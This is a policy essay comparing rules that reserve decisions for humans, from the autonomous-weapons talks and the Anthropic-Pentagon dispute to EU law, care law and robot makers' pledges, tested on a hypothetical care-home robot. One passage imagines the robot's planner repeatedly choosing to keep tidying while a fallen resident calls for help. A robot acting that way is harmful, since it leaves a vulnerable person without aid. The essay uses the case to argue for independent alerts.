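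The American and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day of the September talks. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, they removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack, the words "predictable" and "reliable", and a provision on ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch added that the final version dropped references to explainability and traceability, which help investigators determine how a system chose a target and who is responsible.

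The review of targets was the closest the text came to reserving a decision for humans. The adopted version still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer includes much of what would let a commander exercise them. The wording of that requirement may also have become looser, since in the transcripts both the chair and Turkey's delegate refer to "control and human judgement", which requires only the judgement to be human. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct human control, and that a weapon may still act autonomously within limits that a person authorised earlier.

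The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus might carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a weapon that had classed it as a military target could strike it with the children aboard. The ban would apply "in all circumstances". The ICRC's main argument for it is the risk, rather than the view that some decisions belong to humans however skilled the machine is. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

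### What states agreed in November

The members met again from 16 November to decide whether to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had suggested that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year. A group of seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

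Supporters of new rules argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets. Austria warned in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reported. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said at the preparatory meeting in September that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, an argument close to Arkin's.

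The last session ran through Friday night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

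The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers it a failure. The ambassador is partly right, since the group's earlier task was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules, and neither indicated in November that two more years of drafting would change its position.

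### American directives and a promise about nuclear weapons

The Pentagon issued the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them.

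In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those that disappeared from the text in Geneva. In Geneva, American diplomats were therefore removing some requirements that their own military had already accepted. They may have objected mainly to giving other countries a say in these requirements. The new directive may also drop them, since a department can rewrite its own policy at any time.

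The American and Chinese governments have been clearer, though briefer, about nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This reserves one decision for humans, probably the one people would least like a machine to make. Someone who wants each decision to go to whoever makes it better could agree, because a single error might kill millions and nobody can run a realistic trial.

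The statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles depends heavily on whatever produced the warning, and the two leaders did not promise to keep AI out of warning systems.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits in its contracts. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

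In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't exercise the judgement that trained soldiers do. But he thought they might one day be critical for national defence. Better models and adequate safeguards would apparently remove his objection, so his position is closer to Arkin's than to Asaro's.

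Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons that operated without human involvement. They objected to a private company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they wanted humans involved, so they were mostly arguing about who had the power to insist on it. Because the Pentagon answers to an elected government and Anthropic doesn't, it would be odd if a company's terms of service were a country's main protection against autonomous weapons. But a developer knows more than a general about how its model fails, and companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they think unsafe. In any case, a limit set by a developer is fragile because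 the customer can buy a different model.

Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would apply if a model helped identify hundreds of targets a day, as long as a human made the final decision. According to IANS, The Washington Post had reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but many people presumably worked on them at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone considered each target.

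### San Francisco's police robots

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The police envisioned using robots carrying explosives against someone such as a mass shooter when other options were too dangerous. After a week of protest, the board reversed its decision by the same margin and sent the question back to a committee.

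The robots would have been remotely controlled, and a senior officer would have had to authorise their use, so the machines would have made no decisions themselves. The board's decision, which people often cite as a ban on killer robots, took a method of killing away from the police. Arguments about machines that don't understand what a life is therefore have little bearing on the case.

The reversal better fits the view that the people affected should set the limits. Residents objected to how officers might use force against them, and their representatives listened. Under that view, a later board could allow the robots again if residents changed their minds.

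### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

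The EU's data protection rule on automated decisions reserves a decision for a human, but the person affected can waive that protection. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The law classes some systems that screen job applicants or set priorities for emergency care as high-risk. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

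Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human supervision, but it requires human approval in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical trait, nobody may act on the match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, explains that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Someone who buys a robot for a care home this winter therefore can't rely on Article 14.

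The EU's new Machinery Regulation should affect robots sooner, as it is due to apply from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). Its safety requirements cover machines whose behaviour changes as they learn or that operate with some autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. For some systems, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record safety-related decisions, and those records must remain available for a year.

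The regulation thus gives people a say when the maker defines the task, before any robot enters Mrs Harris's room. This works well for a machine that stacks boxes, but a task defined as "general household assistance" would exclude almost nothing.

### Surgery and care

Regulators treat surgical robots as medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration to market one for particular uses. In the common systems, a surgeon controls the instruments from a console. A company that wants its robot to choose where to cut has to show that this is safe and effective. This reserves such decisions for surgeons only until a company produces good enough evidence, much as Moor recommended.

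A robot that fetches glasses and tidies rooms usually isn't a medical device. Under ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, a wrong autonomous decision should not create an unacceptable risk of harm. The standard covers physical safety and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Ordinary care law often reserves more decisions for people than the rules about machines do. Its protections for residents' freedom and bodies long predate attempts to sell humanoid robots to care homes. In England, a care home that wants to deprive a resident of her liberty when she can't consent normally needs authorisation from the local authority under the Mental Capacity Act. This applies whether a nurse, a lock or a robot keeps her in. An adult who can make her own decisions may also refuse medicine, and the home must respect her refusal even if a robot gives the medicine.

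### China's rules on humanoids

China has many humanoids but has relied mostly on guidelines and standards to govern what they may decide. In 2021, the government's AI governance committee issued ethical norms stating that people should be free to accept or refuse an AI service, to leave it at any time and to stop the system. This is close to the principle of Floridi and colleagues that people should keep the power to decide what to delegate. The norms carry no penalties of their own.

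In 2024, several organisations in Shanghai published governance guidelines for humanoid robots, which call on makers to protect human dignity and safety and to prepare for emergencies. China followed in early 2026 with a national framework for humanoid standards, which includes a part on safety and ethics. Neither document lists decisions that a humanoid must leave to a person.

### The companies' own rules

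In 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics companies promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They said that weapons would damage public trust in robots. The pledge would bar these companies from helping the police with San Francisco's plan, whether a person or a language model controlled the robot. It doesn't cover decisions made by unarmed robots.

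1X says that a remote operator can't connect to its NEO humanoid without the owner's approval, and that owners can set areas where the robot may not go. A household can use these settings to decide whether a stranger should see the bedroom, a question few AI laws would settle.

The company that supplies the robot's language model also has rules. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine and housing without human review. Google has a similar rule for decisions that could harm people's rights. A robot maker that builds its planner on one of these models accepts the rule by contract, but Mrs Harris isn't a party to that contract and has probably never read it. The policies also don't specify how long a review should take, so a nurse who glances at her phone for two seconds might satisfy the wording.

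### The British prime minister's call

On 30 November 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026).

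The word "always" suggests a limit that would remain however much the machines improved, as in the Vatican's texts. But Burnham didn't name any decision that a human must make, and the measures he listed would mostly help people supervise AI and find out when it goes wrong. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, not household robots. For now the call binds nobody, and he indicated that international principles should come before a British law.

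### The limits compared

The last column gives the view that best fits each limit, though the people who wrote it may have had other reasons.

| Limit | Decision withheld | From what | Who must hold it | Does it bind? | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva text, September 2026 | None outright; requires control and human judgement | Autonomous weapons | Commanders and operators | No | Delegate only what people can control and answer for |
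| ICRC's proposed ban | Whether to attack a person | Autonomous weapons | A human | No | Some decisions belong to humans, though the ICRC argues from risk |
| Directive 3000.09 | None outright; requires "appropriate" judgement about force | American weapons with autonomous functions | Commanders and operators | Yes, inside the Pentagon | Control and answerability |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Whether to use nuclear weapons | AI | A human | No | Some decisions belong to humans |
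| Anthropic's exception | Selecting and attacking targets with no human involved | Claude | Military personnel | Only if the customer signs | Whoever decides better, with control |
| San Francisco, 2022 | Whether to kill with a robot | The police, even by remote control | Nobody | Yes, until the city changes it | The people affected choose |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Fully automated processing | Someone able to change the result | Yes, with exceptions | The people affected choose |
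| AI Act, Article 14 | Only whether to act on a biometric match | High-risk AI | Two people for a match; trained overseers otherwise | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Control and answerability |
| Machinery Regulation | Whether to go beyond the defined task | Learning or autonomous machines | The maker, who defines the task | From 20 January 2027 | Control and answerability |
| Medical device law | Uses without the required approval | Surgical and other medical robots | Usually a clinician | Yes | Whoever decides better |
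| ISO 13482 | None; limits the risk from wrong decisions | Personal care robots | Nobody in particular | Usually voluntary | Whoever decides better |
| English care law | Whether to deprive a resident of liberty | The home and its equipment | Normally the local authority | Yes | Some decisions belong to humans |
| China's 2021 norms | Whether to use, leave or stop an AI service | AI systems | The user | No | The people affected choose |
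| Robot makers' pledge, 2022 | Whether to arm a robot | The companies and their customers | Nobody | A public promise | None of the four |
| 1X's settings | Whether a remote operator may connect | The company's operators | The owner | As company policy | The people affected choose |
| Model developers' policies | High-stakes decisions without review | Their language models | A human reviewer | By contract | Control and answerability |
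| Burnham's call, 2026 | None named | AI in general | Humans | No | Some decisions belong to humans; control and answerability |

The limits that most firmly reserve a specific decision for humans tend to be the least binding. Governments readily say that a human should decide whether to start a nuclear war, but they have not made that a treaty. The European rules that bind companies mostly require that someone be able to intervene, which is easier for a manufacturer to build and for an inspector to check.

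### Which of the robot's choices do these rules reserve?

Suppose all the civilian rules applied in Mrs Harris's care home, including those not yet in force. No country has this combination, so this is a generous test. The robot has the same seven choices to make as on the morning it came to tidy her room before lunch.

| Choice | Rule that comes closest | Does a human have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
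| What "tidy" means | Machinery Regulation | No, if tidying is within the defined task |
| Whether to offer the pills | Model developer's policy | Probably, if offering them counts as a medical decision |
| Mrs Harris's lunch or Mr Dunn's call | AI Act, if this counts as emergency triage | No, but someone must be able to override the robot |
| Whether to throw away the letters | GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not |
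| Whether her "no" counts | Care law | She decides about medicine if she is able to; otherwise a human does. For letters, no AI rule says |
| When to stop | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | No, but a person must be able to stop it |
| When to ask for help | Model developer's policy | Only where the policy requires review |

The decisions about the pills and her refusal of medicine are the best protected, and care law would mostly have protected them even without rules about AI. The other decisions stay largely with the planner.

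The letters are the hardest case for Article 22. If the robot bins an envelope about a hospital appointment, Mrs Harris may miss the appointment and become seriously ill. Her lawyer could argue that the robot processed her personal data by reading the envelope and made a decision that significantly affected her. The maker's lawyer would reply that the decision was only about a piece of paper. Even if she won, her right to have a human intervene would be of little use once the cleaners had emptied the bin.

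She might also have explicitly agreed to let the robot handle her post. Such consent would generally be valid in law, but a court would still have to ask whether she knew that "post" included hospital letters.

Mr Dunn's call shows a different gap. The AI Act treats systems for emergency triage as high-risk, a rule presumably written for hospitals and ambulance services. A household robot that turns left or right in a corridor may also be doing triage, even if nobody calls it that. If the maker sold it for tidying and carrying, a regulator might not check how it responds to shouts.

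### Many small decisions

Most of these rules assume that the decision is a single, identifiable event, such as a bank refusing a loan, a commander ordering a strike or a surgeon making a cut. The law can then require a person to be involved at that moment. A language model that plans a robot's actions can produce the same kind of result through dozens of choices, each too minor for anyone to regulate.

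Suppose Mr Dunn has fallen and calls out while the robot is tidying. After each 20-second step, the planner chooses between going to him and continuing to tidy. Each time, it estimates that he probably called out for no reason and that one more step will make little difference, so it continues. After 15 steps, he has been on the floor for five minutes. The rules in the table didn't prevent this because none of them forbids a 20-second delay, and the robot never decided to leave him there for five minutes.

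Courts can sometimes treat an earlier step in a process as the decision itself. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

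That reasoning could apply to a nurse who approves a restraint because of the robot's report. If she relied heavily on it, a court might treat the report itself as the decision. That would be a legal answer to Davidovic's worry about approval in name only. But the judges in the SCHUFA case could examine a single score, while Mr Dunn's family would have 15 small choices to examine, some of which may have left no record.

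The Geneva draft suggests another approach by limiting the number of attacks as well as the kind. A limit on quantity or time applies to the total, so it doesn't depend on identifying which choice mattered most. The draft also usefully bars a system from "significantly" changing its mission parameters, though a planner could still make many small changes that add up to a new mission.

Liability law also covers the combined effect of a robot's decisions, but only after they cause harm. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even without proof of carelessness. Mr Dunn's family would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but they wouldn't have to identify a single fatal decision. The risk of such claims may lead manufacturers to test for slow responses, but it doesn't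 help someone who is already lying on the floor.

A care home could borrow the idea of a limit on the total without waiting for a law. Separate software could alert the nurse if any call for help went unanswered for 60 seconds, regardless of the planner's assessment. After the robot had thrown away ten items, the software could stop it until someone checked the bag. The alert would reach Mr Dunn four minutes sooner. The bag check would work only if someone did it before the cleaners came and the hospital letter was still in the bag, not in the box by the door.
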